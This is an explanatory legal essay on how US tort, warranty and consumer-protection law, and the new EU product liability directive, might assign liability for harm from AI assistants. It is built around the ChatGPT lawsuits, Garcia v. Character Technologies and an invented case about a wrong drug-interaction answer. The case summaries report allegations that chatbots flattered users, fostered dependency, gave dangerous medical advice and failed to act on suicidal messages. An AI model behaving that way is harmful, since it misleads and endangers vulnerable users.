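# How tort and warranty law would assign liability for general-purpose AI assistants used as doctor, lawyer or counselor

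## Torts, warranties and the assistants they would apply to

A general-purpose assistant is an AI system that a company offers for open-ended use, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. People use the same assistant to fix a spreadsheet and to ask whether a mole looks cancerous, whether a landlord can keep a deposit, or whether life is worth living. When a wrong answer harms the user, no general federal statute in the United States settles who pays. Lawyers have to bring the claim under older tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract, or warranty law, which covers the promises of quality that go with a sale. The usual defendant is the developer, the company that trains the model and decides how it behaves by default. A plaintiff may also sue a deployer, a company that builds the developer's model into its own app or service.

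Many people could have such a claim. OpenAI (2026), in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September. In August 2025 its figure was a little over 700 million, including 67.7 million in the United States, according to a plaintiffs' memorandum attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. In October 2025 it reported that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million people a week on a base of 800 million. Counts of legal questions are harder to find. All these figures are OpenAI's own, and they measure what people ask rather than how many act on the answers, though a claim for harm nearly always depends on someone having acted.

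### The routes to compensation

Nearly all the relevant law is state law, which federal courts also apply when they hear tort disputes between citizens of different states. Each state has its own precedents and statutes, but these are similar across states because they draw on common models. The model for torts is the Restatement, an influential summary of American common law by the American Law Institute, which courts may follow or reject. The model for sales of goods is Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which is in force in nearly every state. Federal law matters mainly as a source of defenses. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) predicts that developers will invoke the First Amendment and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from suits over content that other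 people supply.

**Negligence** is a failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. The evidence concerns the developer's conduct, including what it tested before release, what it knew about wrong answers, and how it responded to complaints. A developer that took every reasonable precaution should win, however bad the answer was. A successful plaintiff recovers her medical costs, lost earnings and an amount for pain and suffering. Most states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, without bodily injury or property damage, so that loss is much harder to recover. This restriction affects a user who loses a house through bad legal advice far more than one who ends up in hospital.

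Under section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), **strict product liability** makes the seller of a defective and unreasonably dangerous product liable for physical harm to the user even if the seller took all possible care. The plaintiff must show that the defendant was in the business of selling the product, that the product was defective when it left the defendant's hands, and that the defect caused the injury. Most states recognize such claims, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Compensation for bodily injury is much the same as in negligence. In either kind of case, a court may add punitive damages if the defendant behaved badly enough. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud for such an award.

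Product defects come in three kinds. A manufacturing defect occurs when one unit departs from its intended design, such as a bottle with a hairline crack. A design defect is a fault in the design itself, shared by every unit, that makes the product more dangerous than the law allows. A warning defect occurs when the warning about a risk is missing or too weak, and a reasonable warning would have reduced the harm. The first eight ChatGPT suits in California plead design and warning defects but not manufacturing defects. That fits the technology, since everyone who uses a given version uses the same model.

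How a plaintiff proves a design defect varies by state. Under one test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Another test weighs the design's risks against its benefits, and the Restatement (Third), published in 1998, requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design. California accepts either test. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), its supreme court held that once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

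The burden of proof could matter a good deal for language models, whose makers cannot fully explain particular outputs. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to that effect, and suggests that such systems may not fit the usual arguments about feasible alternatives. The difficulty seems real but easy to overstate, because a plaintiff only needs to identify a workable change that would have made the harmful answer rarer, such as checking drug questions against a reference database. An expert can measure the effect by running the model with and without the change on the same questions, even if no one can explain why it gave a particular answer.

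**Warranty** claims rest on the bargain between seller and buyer. An express warranty is a statement of fact, promise, description or sample that becomes part of the sale and binds the seller. An implied warranty is a promise of quality that the law adds even if the seller says nothing, most commonly that the goods are fit for their ordinary purposes. Under the UCC, the buyer must show a sale of goods, a warranty, goods that fell short of it, a resulting loss, and notice to the seller within a reasonable time of discovering the problem. The buyer does not have to prove that the seller was careless or that the product was unreasonably dangerous, so an assistant could be safer than all its rivals and still breach a promise about its accuracy.

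Basic warranty damages are the difference between the value of the goods as promised and their value as delivered, which is very little money for a monthly subscription. The UCC also allows consequential damages, including damages for personal injury that the breach proximately caused, and these make the claim worth bringing. Even so, the memorandum attached to the San Francisco Superior Court order lists no warranty claims in the first eight ChatGPT suits. One likely reason is that Article 2 covers goods, and a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers does not fit that category neatly. Another may be that those complaints focus more on how the assistant behaved than on what advertisements promised.

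**Consumer-protection statutes** are a fourth route to liability. Every state forbids deceptive business practices in some form. A private plaintiff typically has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and that she suffered a loss as a result. In many states she doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. Remedies vary widely. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff can get her money back and an order to stop the practice, but not damages for losses such as a hospital bill. Other states allow fixed sums, multiplied damages or attorneys' fees. Because these statutes generally cover both goods and services, the plaintiff can often avoid a dispute over which one the assistant is.

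State officials can enforce the same statutes. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate suits against OpenAI, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as unfounded claims of safety and also reports an allegation that the company falsely presents its product as generally "trustworthy and reliable". The complaints list dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice among the harms. Such suits mostly seek penalties and changes in business practice, so an injured user cannot count on them to cover her losses.

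### From complaint to verdict

A civil suit starts with a complaint, which sets out the facts the plaintiff alleges and the claims based on them. The defendant usually responds by asking the court to throw the case out, through a motion to dismiss in federal court or a demurrer in California's courts. At this point, called the pleading stage, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

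If they would, the parties move to discovery, a slow and expensive process in which they exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. In the first eight ChatGPT cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the San Francisco Superior Court that they expected to need testimony from at least 20 company personnel, 15 experts and 25 lay witnesses, along with terabytes of records. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, which a judge grants when the evidence leaves no real factual dispute for a jury. Any remaining claims go to trial, where the plaintiff generally has to prove that her case is more likely true than not. The loser can appeal. Most suits settle before this process ends.

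A plaintiff who gets past the pleading stage has not yet proved anything. For example, a federal magistrate judge narrowed a proposed class action over the amount of use that Anthropic's top-tier Claude subscriptions offered, but let the rest proceed because the advertising was "plausibly misleading", according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. The court had not yet heard evidence on whether the advertising misled anyone.

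The same caution applies to *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the best-known chatbot ruling so far. It let claims over a teenager's suicide go forward, and the parties later settled before the court reached the merits. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written to advise the companies, notes that courts have yet to adopt a general theory of duty or defect for these systems. Other rulings are narrower still. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in San Francisco refused to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. The issue was whether related state cases overlapped enough to justify a pause, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

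### The ChatGPT cases in California

The largest group of these claims is in San Francisco. The first, *Raine v. OpenAI*, was filed in August 2025 over the death of a 16-year-old boy. Seven more suits followed on a single day that November, and their plaintiffs asked for one judge to manage all eight. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted the request and added four newer cases, for a total of twelve from four counties. OpenAI had supported the request, while the Raine family and another plaintiff, First County Bank, had opposed it. The coordinated proceeding is titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 (JCCP 5431).

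Coordination puts one judge in charge of the motions and discovery that the cases share, so that the parties do not question the same engineer repeatedly. Unlike in a class action, each plaintiff keeps her own claim and may have her own trial.

The first eight suits all concern GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, and harm that arose in or after April 2025. Five involve deaths, including those of two minors. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released the model without reasonable safety testing and that the model fostered dependency by design. They point to its human-like mannerisms, its round-the-clock availability, its sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with and flattering the user) and its memory, which stored intimate details. Every complaint combines strict product liability, negligence and unfair business practices. Four add negligence per se, the doctrine that treats breach of a safety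 statute as evidence or proof of carelessness; the statute here is California's ban on assisting suicide. OpenAI disputes the premise of the product claims. Its filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review.

Since February the docket has mostly grown. Judge Murphy froze challenges to the complaints until the cases had a permanent judge, who is now Ethan Schulman. At a hearing on July 24, the plaintiffs' lawyers said the number of suits, then about two dozen, could soon reach 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August Schulman approved four co-lead counsel and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, who by then were suing Microsoft as well as OpenAI (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

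By December 1, 2026, the count had reached 33, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) in The San Francisco Focal, a small local outlet. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, is among the newest plaintiffs. His father spoke to KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. The family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when Mathias began to express suicidal thoughts. No case in the group has gone to trial, and the parties still dispute whether ChatGPT is a product.

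Most of the early coordinated suits concern despair and delusion, with the assistant serving as a counselor or friend. Two suits in California state court involve something closer to ordinary medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes one in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT practiced medicine without a license by designing a schedule for tapering the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes the other, in which a Florida pastor alleges that bad medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

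### An invented case: Mara

Real complaints tend to involve many features, months of conversation and several kinds of harm, which makes it hard to see the effect of any single rule. A simpler, invented case makes that effect easier to see.

Mara pays $20 a month for a general-purpose assistant. One advertisement for it offers "expert help for every part of life", and another says it "answers health questions as accurately as a physician". A line under the chat box says the assistant can make mistakes. Mara asks whether she can take two medicines together, and the assistant wrongly tells her that the combination is safe. She takes both and suffers $300,000 in losses.

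Mara is an adult who was not in crisis, and a pharmacist could have caught the error in a minute, so her case lacks much of what makes the San Francisco suits difficult. It still raises the question of whether what she subscribed to is a product. It also raises a question not pleaded in the first eight suits, which is whether the company must honor the claims in its advertisements.

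## Deciding whether an assistant is a product, a service or speech

A plaintiff's lawyer has to decide how to classify the assistant before choosing which claims to bring. Strict liability for defects covers only products. Article 2 of the UCC and its warranties cover only sales of goods, and courts define "goods" separately from "products". If the assistant's answers count as speech, the First Amendment may limit liability for them even if the assistant is also a product or a good. These categories can overlap, as with a printed newspaper, which is both a product and a good and contains protected speech.

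If Judge Schulman accepts OpenAI's view that ChatGPT is a service, the San Francisco plaintiffs lose their strict liability claims but can still argue negligence, which also applies to services. The classification therefore matters most to plaintiffs who can't show that the company was careless.

### Mushroom guides and flight charts

The leading case on harmful information is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher for strict product liability, breach of warranty, negligence and misrepresentation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied California law and ruled against them on every claim.

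Judge Joseph Sneed reasoned that a book's paper and print may be a product, but its ideas and expression are not. He worried mainly that authors who faced liability without fault would stop writing about anything that might hurt a reader. The plaintiffs proposed limiting this liability to books that teach a dangerous physical activity, but Sneed saw no workable line between a book on how to exercise and a book on how to live.

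The plaintiffs had a better argument in cases about aeronautical charts, which pilots use to land when they cannot see the ground. Several courts had already held that these charts were products, even though a chart is only information on paper. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), an airliner crashed on its approach to Las Vegas. The numbers on the chart were correct, but it showed two views of the approach at the same size although their scales differed by a factor of five. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the chart accurately showed a faulty landing procedure that the federal government had designed.

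Sneed distinguished the charts as "highly technical tools". He wrote that a chart is like a compass, while the mushroom guide is like a book on how to use a compass. A compass can be defective because it explodes in someone's hand or because it malfunctions and leads its owner over a cliff. He added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might belong with the compass. That remark was not necessary to the decision, and software that wrote paragraphs was rare in 1991, but lawyers suing AI companies could cite it to argue that an assistant is a product.

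The distinction is less firm than the opinion suggests. People also use a mushroom guide as a tool for avoiding poisonous mushrooms, and the chart in *Brocklesby* was dangerous because its information was wrong. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, published seven years after *Winter*, defines a product in section 19(a) as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". It also includes other items, such as electricity, when their distribution and use are "sufficiently analogous" to those of tangible property. Section 19(b) excludes services. The commentary approves of decisions that refused strict liability for false information in books, and it suggests that even a bad chart is better treated as a misrepresentation than as a defective product.

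*Winter* also limits negligence claims, because the Ninth Circuit held that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of its books. But Putnam had neither written nor edited the guide; it had bought finished copies from a British firm. A developer that trained the model and shaped its answers looks more like an author than like Putnam, and the court did not decide whether authors are liable. The court also accepted that a publisher can take on a duty to investigate, citing a case in which the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* was liable for a product it had examined and given its seal.

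### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida made the first detailed attempt to apply this law to a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Character.AI is an app in which users talk to AI characters, including fictional people, celebrities and self-described therapists. Sewell Setzer III began using it at 14 and died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, whose share of any liability is a separate question. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims go forward.

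Character Technologies argued that product law covers neither a service nor "intangible content and ideas", in a motion that George Mason University quotes. Conway agreed that courts generally do not treat words, images or ideas as products, citing later cases in the *Winter* line about violent video games and films. But she also relied on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a pedestrian claimed that the Lyft app had distracted the driver who hit him. The Florida trial court held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea expressed in it.

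Conway then separated Garcia's allegations about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, from those about design. The design allegations were that the app did not confirm users' ages, offered no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and gave its characters human mannerisms. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

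In the sentence just before that holding, Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Read broadly, this removes the distinction altogether, because everything a chatbot produces is possible only because of its design. A narrower reading fits the rest of the opinion better. Under that reading, a plaintiff may recover for harm that came through a conversation if the plaintiff can point to a separate design choice that led to it. Conway did not say how separate the choice has to be.

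Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive speech. But it still had to show that a language model's output is speech, and she found that it had offered little beyond analogies to video game characters and social media posts. For her, this depended on whether the output is expressive. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which Barrett raised the possibility that no human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. She did not hold that it was unprotected, though people often describe the ruling that way.

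The company asked to appeal immediately, and Conway refused in July 2025, according to National Law Review. The free-speech group FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) had urged an appeal, arguing that if AI output were unprotected, government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. It also warned that private plaintiffs could sue to force developers to remove ideas the plaintiffs dislike. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review either ruling in that case. Other judges may follow Conway's opinion but don't have to. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* on Eric Goldman's blog suggested that early wins like this might give plaintiffs "false hope".

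### Whether wrong medical advice is a design defect

Garcia could name several defects that had little to do with any particular message. Mara's case is harder because one false sentence about two medicines caused all her harm. If she pleads only that the answer was wrong, she is in much the same position as the mushroom hunters.

Her lawyer would therefore base the claim on the assistant's design. The developer could have made the assistant check drug questions against an interaction database, ask about doses, or refer the user to a pharmacist when its answer was uncertain. The developer would reply that none of these steps would have mattered if the answer had been true. A missing age check exposes children to a whole class of conversations, whereas a missing database check does harm only through false answers. The mushroom hunters could also have argued that the publisher should have employed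 a toxicologist, and they would still have lost.

The aeronautical chart cases weaken that reply, though it is a serious one. Whether two drugs interact dangerously is a checkable fact, like the height of a hill near a runway. The assistant gives one person an answer about her own situation, for her to use. The answer involves no one's opinions or literary expression. But the same model also discusses religion and politics in the same ordinary language, and a judge may not want to decide an app's legal status sentence by sentence.

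A judge who follows *Garcia* would probably allow a design claim over the missing database check but dismiss a claim based on the false sentence alone. Legal and psychological advice would split in a similar way. A wrongly calculated filing deadline resembles an error on an aeronautical chart, while advice on whether to forgive one's father is much closer to the ideas that *Winter* protects.

The two medical suits in California state court would test this distinction. The alleged tapering schedule in the epilepsy case, which Law360 reported, is about as similar to a flight chart as a chatbot's output can be. The pastor's claim looks harder to classify, because courts will be much more reluctant to call spiritual guidance a defective product.

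### Feature by feature: the social media cases

Courts faced this question before the chatbot cases, in thousands of suits over social media and children's mental health. In March 2023 a California trial court held in *Jacobs v. Meta* that Facebook as a whole was more like a service than a product, without considering its recommendation algorithms. That November, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court in Oakland analyzed each feature the plaintiffs challenged rather than classifying whole platforms, asking whether it was more like tangible property or ideas and expression. Parental controls and age verification, for example, have physical counterparts in childproof caps and locks, and claims about them could proceed.

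California's coordinated social media litigation reached a different result. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court rejected the strict product liability claims in the plaintiffs' master complaint but let negligence claims continue.

The first of Kuhl's cases to reach a jury ended on March 25, 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M., said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Good Morning America reported that ten of the twelve jurors sided with the plaintiff on every question about negligence and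 failure to warn. Both companies disagreed with the verdict, and Google said it would appeal, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

The jury in K.G.M. did not decide that software is a product, though some people will cite the case as proof that it is. Kuhl had already removed strict liability from the case. The verdict is better evidence that plaintiffs can win substantial sums without software being classed as a product, at least where they can show what the company knew about the risk. It sets no precedent, and a claim about compulsive use differs a good deal from a claim about a wrong answer.

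Gonzalez Rogers's method transfers well to an assistant's age checks, memory, crisis detection and reminders to take a break, which a court could treat as separate features. It transfers less well to the model itself, because the model writes the content and is also the component that plaintiffs most want to call defective. On social media, other people write the content, so a judge can separate it from the platform's features with some confidence.

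Plaintiffs may not need much to get past the pleading stage on this point. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a San Diego judge accepted the bare allegation that the Uber app was a product and left the plaintiffs to prove it later. The judge also noted that one California trial court's written decision does not bind another, so Judge Schulman is free to disagree with Judge Kuhl.

Few courts have ruled on chatbots since *Garcia*. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* paraphrases the company as arguing that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one". OpenAI also argues that chatbots aren't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting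 Suit* reports that one victim's widow has answered that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct. The question is also still open in San Francisco.

### The First Amendment and Section 230

If a higher court holds that an assistant's answers are speech, strict liability for them would be hard to defend. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled that states may not impose defamation liability without some fault, and a developer would argue that the same principle applies to false statements about medicines. Negligence claims would be more likely to survive. Doctors also advise patients in words, and in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Supreme Court treated malpractice suits as a traditional and legitimate way to regulate professional conduct. It is less clear whether that tradition extends to a developer with no license to practice. Even in *Winter*, the court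 treated the First Amendment as only a "gentle tug" against creating a new duty for publishers, rather than a complete bar.

Section 230, which Congress enacted in 1996, is a separate defense. It prevents courts from treating the provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that comes from another "information content provider". The statute defines that term to include anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a company that helps to create harmful content has no immunity for it.

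A developer can make a respectable argument for immunity. The model learned from text other people wrote, and it writes only in response to users. Courts have protected search engines that display automated extracts from websites, and a summary of several websites is arguably a better version of the same service. If rewording content always made a company its creator, even a search engine's short previews could lose protection.

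The argument against immunity is stronger for most answers. When the assistant tells Mara that her combination is safe, that sentence may exist nowhere else. No website owner wrote it, and Mara supplied only the question. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a site loses immunity when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. In Mara's case, the falsehood came from the developer's system. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* that AI-written text falls outside the statute because it goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said much the same.

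The result could depend on how the assistant answered. If it had quoted a pharmacy's website word for word and linked to the page, the developer would have a much better case for immunity. It is harder to say whether immunity covers an answer that blends several pages, one of them wrong. Plaintiffs can also sue over a design choice. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim that Snapchat's speed display encouraged reckless driving, because the claim did not depend on what any user had posted.

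The First Amendment and Section 230 defenses are hard to combine. Section 230 covers information provided by someone else, and a developer that calls the output its own protected expression has more or less admitted that it was not. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, used similar logic in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), where it treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech and denied immunity for them. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies avoided some of this tension by relying on its users' right to receive speech. Its motion rested on the First Amendment and did not ask for Section 230 immunity, so the case leaves open whether that immunity applies.

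### Whether a subscription is a sale of goods

To enforce the advertisement under Article 2, Mara has to show a sale of goods. Article 2 defines goods as things that are movable when the parties identify them to the contract, and a sale as the passing of title to the buyer for a price. Her subscription doesn't fit either definition well, because the model stays on the company's servers and she never takes title to anything.

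Courts have stretched these definitions to cover software. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), the Third Circuit held that a computer program was a good once it was on a disk, and compared it to music on a compact disc. Judges have often treated software that customers install on their own machines as a good, but they have been much less willing to do this for software that customers pay to access remotely. By that reasoning, a model that someone downloads and runs at home is closer to a good than ChatGPT is, although the user usually gets a license and often pays nothing.

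Many transactions mix goods with services, and most courts decide those cases by their **predominant purpose**. The usual source is *Bonebrake v. Cox* (1974), about a contract to supply and install used bowling equipment. The court asked whether the contract was mainly for the equipment or the labor. It found that the contract was mainly for the equipment, so Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code governed all of it, including the labor. If the service predominates, the buyer traditionally gets no Article 2 warranty, even on the goods.

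In 2022 the sponsors of the UCC proposed amendments that soften this, and more than half the states have adopted them. The amendments apply to a "hybrid transaction", which combines a sale of goods with services, a lease or a license of something else. If the goods predominate, Article 2 governs the transaction, though other law may still apply to the parts that are not goods. If they do not, the Article 2 rules that concern the goods themselves still apply. A buyer of a smart speaker with a built-in assistant would keep her warranty on the speaker either way, and could argue for a warranty on the assistant if the speaker was the main thing she paid for.

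The rules for hybrid transactions don't help Mara much, because her transaction included no goods. She could ask a court to apply Article 2 by analogy, as some courts have done for leases and licenses, or she could sue for breach of an ordinary contract and treat the advertised accuracy as one of its terms. The contract claim seems more promising because it avoids the definition of goods, although the company's terms of service will probably say that advertisements are not part of the agreement.

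Users of a free tier face an additional obstacle to a warranty claim, because a sale requires a price. Article 2 allows a price "in money or otherwise", so a plaintiff could argue that her data or attention was the price. Few courts have considered this argument for an AI service. The lack of a sale does not rule out a tort claim, since *Garcia* cites a Florida Supreme Court decision that extended strict liability to businesses that lease products. A free user could therefore have a product liability claim but no warranty claim.

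### The European Union's answer

A legislature can settle much of this question by defining "product" in a statute. The European Union did so in Directive 2024/2853, which replaces its 1985 product liability rules. The new definition expressly includes software, and the directive's introductory text clarifies that this applies whether the software is on a device or accessed through the cloud. The directive treats AI providers as manufacturers. It also covers products that a business supplies free of charge, which includes the free tiers of AI assistants. It exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. In the United States, Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a bill with a similar definition, in September 2025.

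Even so, European law keeps a version of the distinction between products and ideas. In *VI v. Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's introductory text preserves that result by stating that information, such as the content of e-books and media files, is not a product.

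A developer's argument that Mara's answer was also information looks weaker in Europe than in an American court. An assistant's function is to produce answers, so a wrong answer is a fault in how the software performs, whereas a newspaper that prints wrong advice still works as a newspaper. Courts will have to decide how far the exclusion for information extends. The directive covers death, bodily injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a tenant who loses a deposit through bad legal advice would have to rely on other national law.

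The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and the old rules still cover earlier products. The directive treats a substantially modified product as new, even if the change comes through an update or an AI system's continued learning. When an assistant changes every few weeks, a European user who sues over an answer from 2027 may therefore first have to show that the model behind it was new or substantially different from its predecessor.

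December 9 is also the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025, when some other governments were still working on drafts. A directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties, so an injured user in a country that misses the deadline cannot enforce it directly against a developer. Her court must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. If that fails, she may have a claim against the state for its delay.

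## Deciding whether an advertisement created an express warranty

The company told Mara in its advertising that the assistant "answers health questions as accurately as a physician", and this claim is her best evidence about the bargain. If a court applies Article 2 of the UCC to her subscription, section 2-313 determines which of the seller's statements are binding.

### What counts as a warranty

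Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-313*, which is nearly the same in other states, a seller can create an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise that "relates to the goods", by describing the goods, or by showing the buyer a sample or model. The goods must then match what the seller said or showed if it became "part of the basis of the bargain".

Under the second part of the section, which the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes publishes in its standard form, a seller can create an express warranty without intending to and without using a word like "guarantee". That part excludes mere opinion and praise, so a court has to separate factual claims from puffery.

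According to the drafters' official comments, reprinted in the D.C. Code, the description is the core of what the seller agreed to sell. A company that sells a "drug interaction checker" has to deliver something that checks drug interactions, even if the contract has a general clause disclaiming all warranties. A description doesn't have to be in words, since blueprints and technical specifications can describe goods more exactly.

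### Whether the buyer must have seen the advertisement

The hardest phrase in the section is "basis of the bargain". Under the UCC's predecessor, the Uniform Sales Act, a buyer had to show that she relied on the seller's statement when she bought. In 1951, the UCC's drafters replaced that requirement with "basis of the bargain", which they did not define. *Basis of the Bargain in E-Commerce* (Schweitzer, 2023) sorts the resulting decisions into three groups.

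Some courts still require reliance. In *Wojcik v. Empire Forklift*, a New York appeals court rejected a warranty claim because neither the injured worker nor his supervisor had read the promotional literature. Other courts presume reliance and let the seller disprove it. In *Keith v. Buchanan* (1985), a California appeals court took this approach and let a buyer sue over a sailboat's description as seaworthy, even though his own expert had inspected the boat. A third group doesn't consider reliance, and Schweitzer calls this the emerging majority rule.

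| Rule in Mara's state | She subscribed because of the advertisement | She saw it but would have subscribed anyway | She never saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer must prove reliance | Warranty | No warranty | No warranty |
| Court presumes reliance | Warranty | Warranty, unless the company disproves reliance | Probably no warranty |
| Reliance is irrelevant | Warranty | Warranty | Disputed |

The last cell is disputed because a court can stop requiring that the buyer relied on the advertisement but still require that she knew about it. The Third Circuit took that position in *Cipollone v. Liggett* (1990), a cigarette case, reasoning that a statement the buyer never encountered could hardly be part of her bargain. Other courts answer that two buyers who pay the same price should get the same warranty, regardless of what each read. That argument fits subscriptions well, because Mara and her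 neighbor pay the same $20 for the same model.

The official comments help buyers less than they first appear to. Comment 3 says a buyer need not show "particular reliance" on a seller's statements, but it refers to statements made "during a bargain", and an advertisement on a bus comes before any bargaining. Steven Hodaszy, a scholar whom Schweitzer discusses, would therefore require actual reliance for statements to the general public and presume it only for statements made in negotiation. Oregon's supreme court was more generous to buyers in *Autzen v. Taylor Lumber* (1977). It held that a statement can be part of the bargain even if it did not lead the buyer to make the contract, according to the case notes in OregonLaws' *Express warranties by affirmation, promise, description, sample*.

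Mara may also struggle to prove which advertisements she saw. People rarely remember which short video persuaded them to buy something. The company's advertising records could help her case by showing that it served her the physician advertisement twice in the week she subscribed, or hurt it by showing that the company never ran the advertisement in her state.

The European Union avoids most of this dispute. Under its Directive 2019/770 on digital content and services, what a consumer may reasonably expect depends partly on the trader's public statements, including advertising, unless the trader shows that the statement could not have influenced the purchase. The directive covers online services whether or not they count as goods, and it applies even when the consumer provides personal data instead of money. However, it leaves compensation for bodily injury largely to national law.

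### How advertising came to bind manufacturers

Mara bought her subscription directly from the developer. Many people use the same model through a deployer's app or a phone's built-in assistant and have no contract with the developer. Courts once rejected such buyers' warranty claims for lack of **privity**, the direct contractual relationship between buyer and seller.

The Washington Supreme Court broke with that rule early, in *Baxter v. Ford Motor Co* (1932). Baxter bought a Model A from a dealer in May 1930. Ford's sales literature said the windshield was "so made that it will not fly or shatter under the hardest impact". That October a pebble thrown up by a passing car broke the windshield, and a splinter of glass destroyed his left eye. The dealer's contract disclaimed every warranty, and Ford was not a party to it.

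The court rejected the claim against the dealer but allowed the one against Ford. It reasoned that manufacturers were creating demand through radio, billboards and print, and that it would be unjust to let them escape liability for false claims merely because someone else made the sale. It also stressed that an ordinary buyer could not tell shatterproof glass from ordinary glass by looking. Baxter won a verdict at the new trial, according to the court's later opinion in *Murphy v. Plymouth Motor Corporation*. In *Murphy*, the court refused to extend its earlier ruling to a buyer who could not identify a false statement of fact.

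Mara is in a similar position because she cannot tell whether an answer about two medicines is correct by reading it. The developer would object that she could have asked a pharmacist, but Baxter could also have asked a glazier, and the court considered only what an ordinary person would discover from the usual examination of a car.

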